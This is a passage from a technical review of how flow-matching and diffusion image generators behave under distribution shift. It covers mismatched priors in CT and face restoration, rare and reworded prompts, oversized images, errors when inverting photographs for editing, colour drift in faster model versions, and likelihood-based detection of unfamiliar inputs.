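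It is hard to say how much of this result is due to unfamiliar content. Stable Diffusion 3.0 works on an autoencoder's codes, so every comparison with the measurement has to pass through the decoder, which turns a simple least-squares problem into a much harder optimisation. The consistency score was 1.75 with 32 angles, so the method had not fully fitted the data. The autoencoder may also lose fine detail in a walnut slice. The test used only one solver and one prompt, which is too little to judge how well large generators work as priors in general.

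### Is model size to blame?

Denker and colleagues suggest that larger models are more fragile because they can reproduce their training distribution more closely. WCRR, with about 10,000 parameters, beat TV with every training set. LSR, with 4 million, fell behind TV only after training on ellipses, while the diffusion priors, with about 80 million, usually lost to TV. Song and colleagues found that larger models departed further from the exact field outside the supervision region, which gives the idea some support, although their study did not measure reconstruction error.

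The individual results fit the hypothesis less well. After training on faces, LSR beat the much smaller WCRR by 30.16 to 29.01 decibels. After training on ellipses, DiffPIR beat the much smaller LSR by 27.11 to 26.53 decibels. DiffPIR and DPS both use diffusion priors, yet their results differed by 4.6 decibels after training on faces. Something other than the number of parameters must explain that gap, and the data step is an obvious candidate.

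The small and large models also learn different things. WCRR and LSR learn to remove moderate noise, which depends largely on local texture. Flow and diffusion models must also denoise images that are almost pure noise, so they have to learn the layout of a whole picture. A model that has learned where eyes and mouths go can add more false structure to a picture of something else. This could make generative priors fragile at any size.

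A direct test would be to train several sizes of the same flow on the same images, with the same data step for each. The benchmark did not include this test, and Denker and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models and datasets might change the results. Without such a test, size is a plausible contributor, but choosing a small generative model is not a proven remedy.

### Why a bedroom model can restore faces

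Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*. They restored human faces with a diffusion model trained on pictures of bedrooms, and ran it for only three sampling steps, so its own samples were crude.

Their method searches for starting noise. If G(z) is the image that the model produces from noise z, the software looks for

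the z that minimises ‖A·G(z) − y‖²

The search keeps z at the length that Gaussian noise normally has and uses a held-out part of the measurement to decide when to stop. Early on, the image looks like a bedroom, with straight edges and boxes, and it gradually turns into the face.

The table gives PSNR for restored faces. Most pixels were missing in the first task.

| Prior | Randomly missing pixels | Enlargement, 4× |
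|---|---|---|
| Faces, 3 steps | 33.78 | 31.27 |
| Bedrooms, 3 steps | 32.76 | 30.34 |
| Churches, 3 steps | 32.62 | 30.10 |
| Faces, 1,000 steps, with DPS | 31.98 | 26.82 |

The bedroom model beat DPS, which used a full-strength model trained on faces. That comparison mixes the effect of the prior with the effect of the solver, and Jia and colleagues say they do not claim a weak prior is generally better. The three-step models give a cleaner comparison, in which training on the wrong images lowered the score by about 1 decibel. The drop was larger in some other cases. On church images with missing pixels, a face model scored 1.4 decibels lower than a church model, and its LPIPS was 0.36 rather than 0.23.

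The search probably works because the bedroom model can produce images that it would almost never produce by chance, just as the flow trained on the digits 0 to 8 could make a 9. Fixing the length of z hardly limits the search, because the length of Gaussian noise barely varies. The search uses the model more as a flexible way to describe images than as a record of which images are likely.

Jia and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the amount of data. They replace the prior with a fixed catalogue of M candidate images, each blurred into a small Gaussian. Let m be the number of measured values and δ the gap per value between the misfit of the best candidate and that of the second best. Let C limit how much the prior probabilities of any two candidates can differ. They prove that

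probability of choosing a candidate other than the best-fitting one ≤ C·M·exp(−δm)

A 256 × 256 colour image with 70% of its pixels missing still has about 59,000 measured values, while the low-resolution input for a 16-fold enlargement has 768. With δ = 0.01, a million candidates and C close to 1, the bound is about 10⁻²⁵⁰ for filling in the missing pixels. For the enlargement it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

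This explains how plentiful data can outweigh a prior, but it covers only part of what a shift can do. The constant C must be finite, so the prior must give the true image some probability, and the bound weakens as that probability shrinks. The theorem also concerns the choice between separate candidates. To check that the gap is large enough, Jia and colleagues compared distinct photographs, which differ almost everywhere.

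Two versions of one scan, with and without a small lesion, differ in very few pixels. If the lesion is 10 pixels across and 70% of the pixels are missing, only about 90 of the 59,000 remaining values cover it. The bound gives good reason to expect a restored image to show the right face, but much weaker reason to expect it to reproduce every mark on that face.

Jia and colleagues' other explanation is that different models share local structure. They measured how quickly the similarity between pixels falls with distance in generated images. The curves for crude images of bedrooms and better-quality images of faces had a correlation of 0.9987. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall smoothly will correlate strongly. It is still plausible that a model trained on bedrooms has learned to continue an edge or a smooth surface between known pixels, and that this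 is enough to restore other kinds of images when known pixels are spread throughout them.

Both groups found that restoration failed when the degraded image kept too little information about the original. When Jia and colleagues removed a large square from pictures of churches, a model trained on faces filled the gap with something resembling a face. As the square grew, their method fell further behind DPS with a model trained on churches. At 16-fold enlargement, essentially every method failed, and the weak priors produced blurred, inconsistent pictures.

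### Do informative measurements explain the disagreement?

On photographs, Jia and colleagues found that using the wrong prior lost about 1 decibel when restoring faces, and PnP-Flow's loss on animals was similar in the comparison with PnP-LSR. The two papers' results differ on CT, where PnP-Flow lost at least 6.5 decibels with 128 angles.

The number of measurements alone can't explain this. If it could, the choice of training images should have mattered much less with 128 angles than with 32. The table shows how much PnP-Flow loses compared with training on walnuts.

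| Training images | Loss with 32 angles | Loss with 128 angles |
|---|---|---|
| Human CT | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Ellipses | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Faces | 7.1 | 6.5 |

Using four times as many angles reduced the loss by at most about 1.3 decibels. The quality of each measured value probably matters more than the number of values. A surviving pixel fixes one point of the picture directly and constrains its neighbours. A CT reading adds up everything along a line, and recovering fine detail from many such sums amplifies the noise. A scan with many readings can therefore still constrain small structures only weakly, which lets the prior influence how they are restored.

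Jalal and colleagues (2021), whom Jia and colleagues cite, found that a prior trained only on brain MRI could still reconstruct scans of knees and abdomens. This suggests that medical images are not in themselves the obstacle. MRI records the image's spatial frequencies, which usually makes the problem better conditioned than in CT, so the result is compatible with this explanation.

Results also depend on the solver. DMPlug, an older method that also searches for starting noise, did badly in Denker and colleagues' tests. On photographs with randomly missing pixels, it fell from 30.22 decibels for faces to 23.66 for animals. On walnut CT with 128 angles, it reached only 19.66, even with a model trained on walnuts. Jia and colleagues report that their version usually does better than DMPlug, but by no more than about 1 decibel when the prior matches the images. The bedroom model's success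 may therefore depend on its settings and the noise level, and it doesn't show that searching for starting noise is generally safe.

The best single explanation is that a wrong prior does little harm when the measurements, even with their noise, are informative about the detail in question. This doesn't fully explain the gap between the papers, because the images, instruments and solvers also differ. Applying random masks to walnut slices, or CT measurements to photographs, would help separate these causes. So would lowering the noise for models trained on the wrong images, since Denker and colleagues lowered it only for models trained on walnuts.

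## What has been measured on large text-to-image flows?

Checking whether a prompt is out-of-distribution for an image generator requires the captions in its training set, which a company can withhold even when it releases the model's weights. *RADIANCE* (2026), which presents a method for drawing unusual subjects, defines a concept c as rare when p_data(c) ≈ 0. An outsider can guess that this probability is tiny for a horned, bearded monkfish, but can't calculate it. The walnut test with Stable Diffusion 3.0 has the same problem, because an outsider can't tell how many CT scans the model trained on.

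Researchers therefore test large flows with stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, mostly prompts that seem odd to a person or that other models got wrong. Image size is easier to study because developers often publish the sizes they trained on.

### Unusual combinations

*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly drew "a child riding a swing" but struggled with "a carrot riding a swing". *RADIANCE* attributes such failures to *prior dominance*. For example, when a prompt describes a dolphin with thorns, the dolphin's usual appearance suppresses the thorns.

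Kang and colleagues tested three large flows on RareBench, a set of prompts that describe unusual combinations in eight categories. GPT-4o and human judges scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The table shows scores averaged over the eight categories for the models with and without ToRA, the group's own method.

| Model | Standard, GPT-4o | Standard, people | With ToRA, GPT-4o | With ToRA, people |
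|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 53.5 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57.9 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 66.5 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 79.5 |

On T2I-CompBench, which has more ordinary prompts, the standard models averaged 82.5 to 85.4 when scored by a GPT-based judge. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts and scoring, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much rare prompts lower scores.

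ToRA does not change the network's weights. A prompt enters the network as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Before each transformer block, ToRA finds the directions in which these vectors differ most and stretches the vectors along them by a factor of 1.3, which makes "tower" and "water" easier to tell apart in "an Eiffel tower made of water". It then rotates the weaker directions towards the difference between the prompt's vectors and those of an empty prompt. ToRA includes this rotation because stretching alone can move the vectors away from the prompt's meaning. In a test with 500 random seeds, this happened about a quarter of the time, and those pictures often lacked the rare feature.

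Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have been able to produce many of the pictures they had failed to draw, so a failed prompt is poor evidence that a flow cannot produce the right image. The size of the gain is less certain, because Kang and colleagues compared several stretching factors on RareBench, the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, and 1.3 was the best. FLUX.1-schnell's GPT-4o score for complex scenes with several objects fell from 78.1 to 72.3, although they report gains in every category.

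ToRA also helped with everyday prompts. On GenEval, a test of common objects, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's score for positioning objects correctly from 0.34 to 0.50. The standard FLUX models scored only 0.18 and 0.22 on that task, although all three models scored 0.98 for drawing a single object. A model may therefore fail on an unusual arrangement because it is bad at arrangements in general, rather than because the arrangement is unusual. Matched pairs such as the child and the carrot would separate the two causes, but Kang and colleagues use that pair only as an illustration and report no scores for a matched set.

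In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used photograph captions from MS-COCO as a substitute for the unknown training captions. Some of their prompts pair things that often appear together there, and others pair things that rarely do. A FLUX model got 48.0% of these prompts right, compared with 32.7% of difficult but natural captions. For each type of prompt, they kept the 500 examples that were hardest for three other models, so the scores reflect that selection as well as any effect of rarity.

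Another of their categories tests imagined changes to a scene. One prompt describes a zebra and a giraffe in an enclosure, then replaces the zebra with a panda and removes the giraffe. FLUX scored 20.3% on such prompts. The correct picture, a panda in an enclosure, is probably a familiar image, so the difficulty is in the wording.

FLUX nevertheless had the highest average of the eight image generators that Xu and colleagues tested, at 39.7%. It did especially well on prompts about lettering, scoring 60.4% to DALL·E 3's 21.2%. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) shows that FLUX.1-dev can also draw some unusual subjects, including a boat trailer and an upside-down crashed car, but not how often it succeeds. Both subjects are rare on the road, but they may not be rare in a large collection of photographs.

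### Difficult prompts at the limits of current models

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) assembled 801 prompts that are very hard for current image generators. Examples include 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. A language model that can read images first checks easy requirements, such as whether there are any dice. If the picture passes, software marks the relevant objects, and a fixed program counts or measures them. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

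The table shows the results for five flows. The counterfactual prompts, which contradict common sense, are the closest to a distribution shift. One is for an image of a football team celebrating because it has the lowest score.

| Model | Strict, all prompts | Relaxed, all prompts | Strict, counterfactual | Relaxed, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.3 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
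| FLUX.1 dev | 3.5 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The best image generator in the benchmark, Google's Nano Banana Pro, had a strict score of 23.9. All five flows are clearly far from solving these tasks, but their low scores don't measure the effect of distribution shift. Apart from Qwen-Image, they did about as well on counterfactual prompts as on the rest, which mostly require counting, calculation or geometric precision. Qwen-Image's strict scores differ by only about two pictures, with roughly 90 prompts per category.

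Hu and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and on tasks that need a hidden calculation it rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The image generator was the same throughout, so it had been able to draw many of the answers but not to work them out. They didn't repeat this test with a FLUX model.

The automatic scores agreed with human judgements on 95.3% of 365 questions. However, the scoring leaves out pictures in which the software can't locate the relevant objects, which happened more often with weaker models. Some of those pictures were probably failures, so the weaker models' scores are probably too high.

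### Misspelt and reworded prompts

Random spelling mistakes seem to matter little. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that altering the prompts lowered FLUX-1.1-Pro's average CLIPScore from 32.05 to 32.00. CLIPScore uses a recognition model to measure how similar a picture is to its text. It is coarse, and Hu and colleagues describe it as only weakly related to human judgement, so it may miss a wrong colour or a missing object. Misspelt prompts also may not be out-of-distribution, since web captions contain spelling mistakes too.

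Deliberately chosen changes are more damaging. Xu and colleagues collected altered prompts that had misled other models and tested them on new models. FLUX drew the right objects for 86.0% of these prompts and the right attributes for 70.2%, but the right spatial relations for only 44.2%. Its average, weighted by the number of prompts, was less than one percentage point below that of the best of the eight generators. We can't tell from these figures how much the changes lowered accuracy, because FLUX often gets spatial relations wrong with unaltered prompts too.

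The clearest evidence about the cause comes from older diffusion models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) changed a few characters in each prompt to move the text encoder's output as far as possible. Stable Diffusion XL's images then matched the original captions much better when the model used an encoder trained to resist such changes, so the problem was at least partly in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the same two types of CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion XL, but it also has a larger language encoder, T5, which might compensate.

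Xu and colleagues also rewrote ordinary prompts in Shakespearean English or with rare words and sentence structures. DALL·E 3 and the older DeepFloyd IF lost about 17% of their performance overall, and the other generators lost more than 25% under at least one kind of rewriting. They give no separate figure for FLUX in their discussion of these results. The losses are larger than they would be for randomly chosen prompts, because they kept only prompts that other models got right before the rewriting and wrong afterwards.

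### Images larger than any in training

Image size gives the firmest evidence of a real shift in large flows. According to *UltraImage* (2025), FLUX trained on images from 256 by 256 to 2048 by 2048 pixels, so a request for 3600 by 3600 pixels is outside its training range whatever the prompt. A typical failure is that the same content appears several times across the picture.

Several things change when the image grows. FLUX divides an image into patches and gives each a position code, which rotates parts of the patch's vector by angles that depend on its row and column. Images larger than the trained size have position codes that did not occur in training. The prompt also makes up a smaller share of what the network can attend to. If each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels and the prompt takes up 512 tokens, an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels has 16,384 patches and the prompt's share is 3%. At 3600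 by 3600, there are 50,625 patches and the share falls to 1%. *HiFlow* (2025), a method for making larger images with existing flows, uses separate corrections for the position codes, the spread of attention over more patches, and the ratio of picture to text.

*UltraImage* compares its correction with two standard ways of adjusting position codes. Position interpolation squeezes the new positions into the trained range, while NTK scaling adjusts some rotation speeds more than others. On FLUX at 3600 by 3600, *UltraImage* had an FID 41.31 points lower than position interpolation and 113.41 points lower than NTK scaling. The gap of about 72 points between the two standard methods suggests that the choice of position codes strongly affects quality at this size. The comparison doesn't show how much quality FLUX loses outside its trained range, because all three results are for oversized images.

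*AReA* (2026) comes closer to measuring that loss. It compares FLUX.1's large images with images the same model generates at its native size, using the same prompts, starting seeds and proportions. The FID between the two sets grew with image size. Methods that adjust the position codes reduced this growth, but FID still rose at the two largest sizes. It stayed nearly constant with *AReA*'s own method, which changes how attention works.

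FID shrinks all pictures to 299 by 299 pixels before comparing them, so the drift must involve layout or colour and not only fine detail. *AReA* uses a different reference set for each size, so its scores are more reliable for ranking methods at one size than for tracing how quickly errors grow. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* illustrates that FLUX.1 also handles many sizes and proportions well, which fits the wide range of sizes in its training data.

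### Real photographs run backwards

To edit a photograph with a flow, software often runs the flow backwards to find noise that would produce the photograph, then runs it forwards with a new prompt. Each backward step has to solve

x(t) = x(t + h) − h·v( x(t), t )

where the unknown x(t) appears on both sides. Most software avoids this by using the velocity at the point it already knows, x(t + h).

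The one-pixel flow from earlier shows how badly this can go. The sample that started at 0.600 had reached 0.495 at t = 0.75, where its velocity was 2.020. Stepping back by 0.25 at that velocity gives −0.010, but the sample had been at 0.366 at t = 0.5. Two more steps back give a starting noise of about −0.006 instead of 0.600. Running the flow forwards from there ends at about −0.07 instead of the original +1. Four steps are far too few for serious use, but smaller steps still leave smaller errors of the same kind. *DirectEdit* (2026) describes how these errors build up until the reversed path no longer follows the original one.

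The recovered noise also need not follow the Gaussian distribution that the model assumes for its starting noise, as *DNAEdit* (2025) points out. Editing can therefore start the network from a state unlike those in its training, even when the photograph and prompt are ordinary.

*UniEdit-Flow* (2025) argues that flows are especially vulnerable because their paths are straight and don't cross, so an inaccurate velocity leads to large accumulated errors. But straightness alone can't be the problem. If a sample moved along a perfectly straight path at constant speed, the velocity would be the same at both ends of a step and the usual shortcut would be exact. The problem is that averaging over the training lines can bend the paths sharply, as in the one-pixel example.

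Some editing methods work around the problem, usually with drawbacks. *DirectEdit* stores the states from the backward run and returns to them during the forward run, which stops the errors from accumulating. According to *Optimal Transport for Rectified Flow Image Editing* (2025), methods that reproduce the photograph faithfully tend to limit editing, while those that allow changes introduce artefacts. Beaudouin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing*, note that an earlier method, FTEdit, averages outputs over several inversion steps, which reduces artefacts but takes longer. Their own method avoids inversion. It adds the same noise to the original and the edited version, then uses the difference between the flow's velocities for the two prompts to determine what to change.

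These errors are mainly numerical and can affect any photograph. To find out whether unfamiliar photographs are harder to invert, someone would have to compare them with familiar ones, using the same model and number of steps.

### Faster versions with different habits

Switching to a faster model can also cause a shift. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines details that a prompt leaves open, such as the colour in "a photo of a car". Two models may both draw convincing cars while one draws far more grey ones. The distribution of outputs changes even though the prompts are familiar.

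The group compared 14 pairs, each consisting of a slower generator and its fast replacement. They used 48 everyday objects in four simple prompts and had each model draw 64 pictures per prompt. A language model that can read images then named the main colour. For each prompt, the difference between the two sets is

TV = ½ · Σₖ | P_fast(k) − P_slow(k) |

where P(k) is the share of pictures with colour k. If the slow model draws 50% grey, 30% red and 20% blue cars, and the fast one draws 70%, 10% and 20%, then TV is 0.2. In other words, a fifth of the pictures have moved to another colour. Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, so Yin and colleagues subtract an estimate of that difference.

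Replacing FLUX.1-dev with FLUX.1-schnell gave an adjusted colour shift of 0.203. Two other fast versions of FLUX had shifts of 0.187 and 0.182, and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 had a shift of 0.170. Shifts ranged from 0.054 to 0.303 across all 14 model pairs. FLUX.1-schnell produced more grey and fewer warm-coloured objects than FLUX.1-dev, whereas two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL changed in the opposite direction. Backgrounds shifted much less, by 0.060 for FLUX.1-schnell.

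Image colours barely changed with other fast models, so acceleration does not always cause a large shift. The comparison ran each model at its usual settings, so for FLUX the steps fell from 28 to 4 and the guidance from 3.5 to 0 when the weights changed. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused the shift.

Yin and colleagues' intervals for the adjusted score are too narrow. In their simulation, the score indicated a difference between identical distributions 56% of the time. A second estimator had an error rate of about 5% and ranked the pairs almost identically, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values. Human judges who labelled 1,000 pictures from six of the pairs produced a similar ranking.

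Standard quality scores would not have revealed the change. Differences in CLIPScore explained about 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects, and a measure of aesthetic quality explained less than 1%. A shift away from the slower model isn't necessarily an error, since that model may be no closer to the real world, but it matters to someone who built a product or a dataset around the slower model's output. In one test, a classifier trained on pictures from a fast model reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for one trained on the slower model's pictures.

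Yin and colleagues tried naming the colour in the prompt on five fast models, and this removed 74% to 90% of the shift. When the prompt must leave the colour open, a user can generate four times as many pictures as needed and keep a subset whose colours match the slower model's. For FLUX, this reduced the shift by 35%, as measured by human judges, but it used up much of the time the faster model had saved.

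## Can a flow tell that its input is unfamiliar?

A flow can calculate a likelihood for any image, but a high likelihood is poor evidence that the image resembles the training data, because simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Unfamiliar conditions are harder to detect, since a flow usually turns them into ordinary-looking images along ordinary-looking paths. Researchers have had some success with both problems, by interpreting the likelihood differently or by training the flow to behave abnormally when a condition is unfamiliar.

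### The likelihood of a given image

To score an image x₁, the software runs the flow backwards until it reaches the starting noise x₀. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood:

log p(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(xₜ, t) dt

The first term is the log density of the noise under the Gaussian distribution. The divergence, div v, measures how fast neighbouring points move apart at each moment, and the density falls as they spread. Computing the exact divergence for a whole image takes too long, so the software usually estimates it with random vectors.

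Researchers often report the result in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/d, where d is the number of values in the image. A lower number means a more probable image.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that normalising flows could give images from a different dataset higher likelihoods than images like their training data. In 2019, Serrà and colleagues linked this to image complexity, with simple images tending to get high likelihoods. Those flows were all trained by maximum likelihood, so the training objective was a possible cause. *Multimodal base distributions in conditional flow matching generative models* (Josias and Brink, 2024) tested whether flow matching would avoid the problem. The table gives its results in bits per dimension. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing.

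| Training images | Score on new images of the same kind | Foreign images | Score on foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | SVHN | 2.32 |
| SVHN | 2.11 | CIFAR-10 | 3.83 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.87 | MNIST | 1.75 |
| MNIST | 1.15 | FashionMNIST | 4.68 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned much higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference was 1.10 bits per dimension, or about 3,400 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. The flow trained on clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. This failure can therefore occur without maximum likelihood training.

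The other two flows ranked the images correctly, but perhaps only because their training images were simpler. CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.42 under their own flow and 3.83 under the house-number flow, while house numbers scored 2.11 under their own flow and 2.32 under the CIFAR-10 flow. The score depended much more on the images being scored than on the flow's training images.

Josias and Brink tried to fix this by replacing the single Gaussian used for the starting noise with a mixture that had one component for each class. They hoped that unfamiliar images might fall between the components and get a low density. The scores hardly changed, and the CIFAR-10 flow still gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, with scores of 2.41 and 3.50 respectively.

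### Pixel values or content?

Josias and Brink also tested whether the likelihood depends on what an image shows. They cut CIFAR-10 test images into 4 or 16 patches and shuffled the patches. The FID between the shuffled and original images was 33.42 with 4 patches and 99.45 with 16, so the recognition-network features that FID compares had changed a lot. But the likelihoods fell only slightly, and their distributions overlapped almost completely with those of the intact images.

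In another test, the flow trained on clothing assigned a completely white image a likelihood among the most common values for real clothing. Images of random pixels had the lowest likelihoods, so they could at least be detected as obvious noise. Gambardella and colleagues' flow, trained on celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to solid colour than to random pixels.

Josias and Brink conclude that these flows may depend too strongly on pixel values and too little on content. The shuffling test supports the claim about content better than the claim about pixel values. Cutting a 32 by 32 image into 16 patches separates only about 10% of neighbouring pixel pairs, so most of the local texture survives. The likelihood could therefore change very little even if it depended on how neighbouring pixels relate to one another and not on their individual values.

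Either explanation would make likelihood a poor test of an image's content. Thousands of local relationships in an image contribute to its likelihood, and a misplaced wheel or a missing head may affect only a few of them.

These flows worked directly on pixels. Large image generators usually work on an autoencoder's codes, which might represent content better. Josias and Brink note that Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) got more reliable likelihoods by training normalising flows on features from an image classifier, but those flows could no longer generate images. An autoencoder's codes may not have the same advantage, because they must preserve texture as well as content for the decoder to rebuild the picture.

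### When a likelihood is too high

Even a flow that models the training distribution perfectly can assign a higher likelihood to an image that would almost never occur in the training data than to a typical training image. Suppose each training image has 3,072 values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an image x is then a constant minus ½‖x‖². For a typical image, ‖x‖² is about 3,072, so the log density is about 1,536 below the constant. Halving the image's contrast reduces that gap to about 384, which raises the log density by about 1,152. An image of all zeros has the highest density.

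The model is correct to give the uniform image the highest density of any single image. Almost all of the probability still lies in the thin shell where typical images are, because the shell has vastly more volume. The log density of real training images has a standard deviation of only about 39, so a value 1,152 above average is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong. A detector that flags only low values would miss it.

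Astronomers map matter by measuring weak lensing, the slight distortion that matter causes in light from more distant galaxies. In *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025) trained flow-matching models on simulated maps with three noise levels, then tried to identify which model matched a set of 304 new maps. The raw log densities overlapped too much to show which model was right, but the distance between each map's log density and the typical value for that model identified the correct model for all 304.

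A small error in the noise level is easy to detect by comparing a map's log density with the average for maps drawn from the model doing the scoring. As a rough calculation, suppose we treat a 64 by 64 map as pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.0315 and score it with a model that assumes 0.0345. Its log density is on average only about 32 lower than under the correct model, less than the natural variation of about 45 between maps. But it is about 341 higher than the average for maps drawn from the wrong model.

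The main test was harder. The familiar maps came from simulations of dark matter alone, and the unfamiliar maps included the effects of gas and stars. The table gives the AUROC for telling them apart. Maps with more galaxies per unit of sky have less noise.

| Score based on | 30 galaxies | 50 galaxies | 100 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching likelihood | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
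| Fixed texture features | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Features from a trained network | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The trained network had learned features for estimating cosmological quantities, and those features evidently left out much of what distinguished the two kinds of map. The flow's likelihood used the whole map. Combining five maps separated the two kinds perfectly at the highest noise level, because small differences added up across the maps.

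These results are compatible with the failure on house numbers. The two kinds of lensing map are about equally complex and differ in fine statistical detail, which likelihood is sensitive to. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, however, differ in complexity, which can affect likelihood more than all their other differences. The lensing test was idealised because Diao and colleagues compared maps with the same known cosmology, and they expect detection to be worse when the cosmology is uncertain.

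Diao and colleagues also smoothed some maps, halved the values of others and covered parts of others in a chessboard pattern. Their flow-matching model identified all of the altered maps, while GLOW, a normalising flow, misjudged them. They attribute the difference to GLOW's architecture. Architecture can't fully explain misleading likelihoods, since the flow-matching models that Josias and Brink trained also produced them for photographs.

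### Noise, blur and the direction of the warning

Some of the most common shifts affect image quality but not the subject, such as when a camera is out of focus or a new sensor produces more noise. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested normalising flows on such shifts. The likelihood was extremely sensitive to added noise, but it was high for blurred images and images with shifted colours.

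Another score is the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. In the Gaussian example, this is the length of x, about 55 for a typical image and 28 for one with half the contrast. On real images, the gradient score had the opposite weakness, missing noise but detecting blur and colour changes much better.

Their combined score adds the two deviations from normal:

score = |L − μ_L| / σ_L + |G − μ_G| / σ_G

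Here L is the log-likelihood of the image, G is the size of its gradient, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of L and G on training images. Unusually high or low values of L or G raise the score.

The table gives the average AUROC over many kinds of damage, for CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. CovariateFlow is the group's own normalising flow, which models an image's fine detail given a blurred copy of it.

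| Model and score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| GLOW, likelihood | 0.577 | 0.362 |
| GLOW, gradient | 0.416 | 0.510 |
| GLOW, combined | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 0.583 | 0.255 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient | 0.455 | 0.618 |
| CovariateFlow, combined | 0.749 | 0.723 |

The combined score performed best for both models on both datasets, but it was still far from reliable. Its advantage may come from using two measurements, from responding to deviations in either direction, or both, but the table doesn't show which.

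On the ImageNet subset, CovariateFlow's likelihood was usually higher for damaged images than for intact ones. Treating high likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar input would raise its AUROC there from 0.255 to 0.745, slightly above that of the combined score, but would lower it from 0.583 to 0.417 on CIFAR-10. Whether a high or low score indicates an unfamiliar input depends on the shift, as it did with the uncertainty scores for cell images.

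### Comparing classes for one image

The results on house numbers suggest another way to use likelihood, which is to compare two flows' scores on the same images. The CIFAR-10 flow gave house numbers a better score than CIFAR-10 photographs, but the house-number flow gave them a better score still, 2.11 against 2.32 (lower is better). For CIFAR-10 photographs, the CIFAR-10 flow gave the better score, 3.42 against 3.83. In both cases, the flow trained on the matching dataset gave the better score on average. A simple image scores well under both flows, so comparing them largely cancels out the effect of its simplicity.

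A generative classifier makes this comparison between classes. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y)·p(y)

where y is a class and x is the image. The classifier chooses the class under which the image is most probable, after allowing for how common each class is. It needs only the differences between likelihoods, so anything that raises them equally for every class has no effect.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds generative classifiers from latent diffusion models. The model predicts the noise added to an image, conditioned on each possible class in turn, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest average error. A flow's velocity error could be used the same way, but the paper does not test flows.

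They compared these models with ordinary classifiers, which learn p(y | x) directly, on images where a *shortcut* stops working. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can do well in training by looking at the background. The table gives accuracy in percent. The shifted columns show accuracy on the worst-affected group of images or, for Camelyon, on tissue slides from a new hospital.

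| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, familiar | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Best ordinary or corrected classifier, shifted | Generative classifier, familiar | Generative classifier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

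The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under every shift, though on CelebA they were only half a point ahead of a method that rebalances the classes. All models were trained from scratch, so the comparison leaves out classifiers pretrained on a much larger collection of images.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each model has to learn. An ordinary classifier can stop improving once the background gives the right answer for most training images. A generative model also has to account for the bird, because its loss covers the whole picture. A test on online comments, using models with the same architecture and number of parameters, supported this explanation. The training signal from the majority of comments quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative model. The generative model had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4% compared with 35.7%)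 but lower overall accuracy (79.8% compared with 91.4%).

The generative method isn't always better. In a simulation with Gaussian data, it ignored the shortcut when the genuine feature was reliable, but when that feature became noisier, it did worse than the ordinary method on both familiar and shifted data. Li and colleagues also say that diffusion-based classifiers require an impractical amount of computation, since they need many network evaluations per class for every image.

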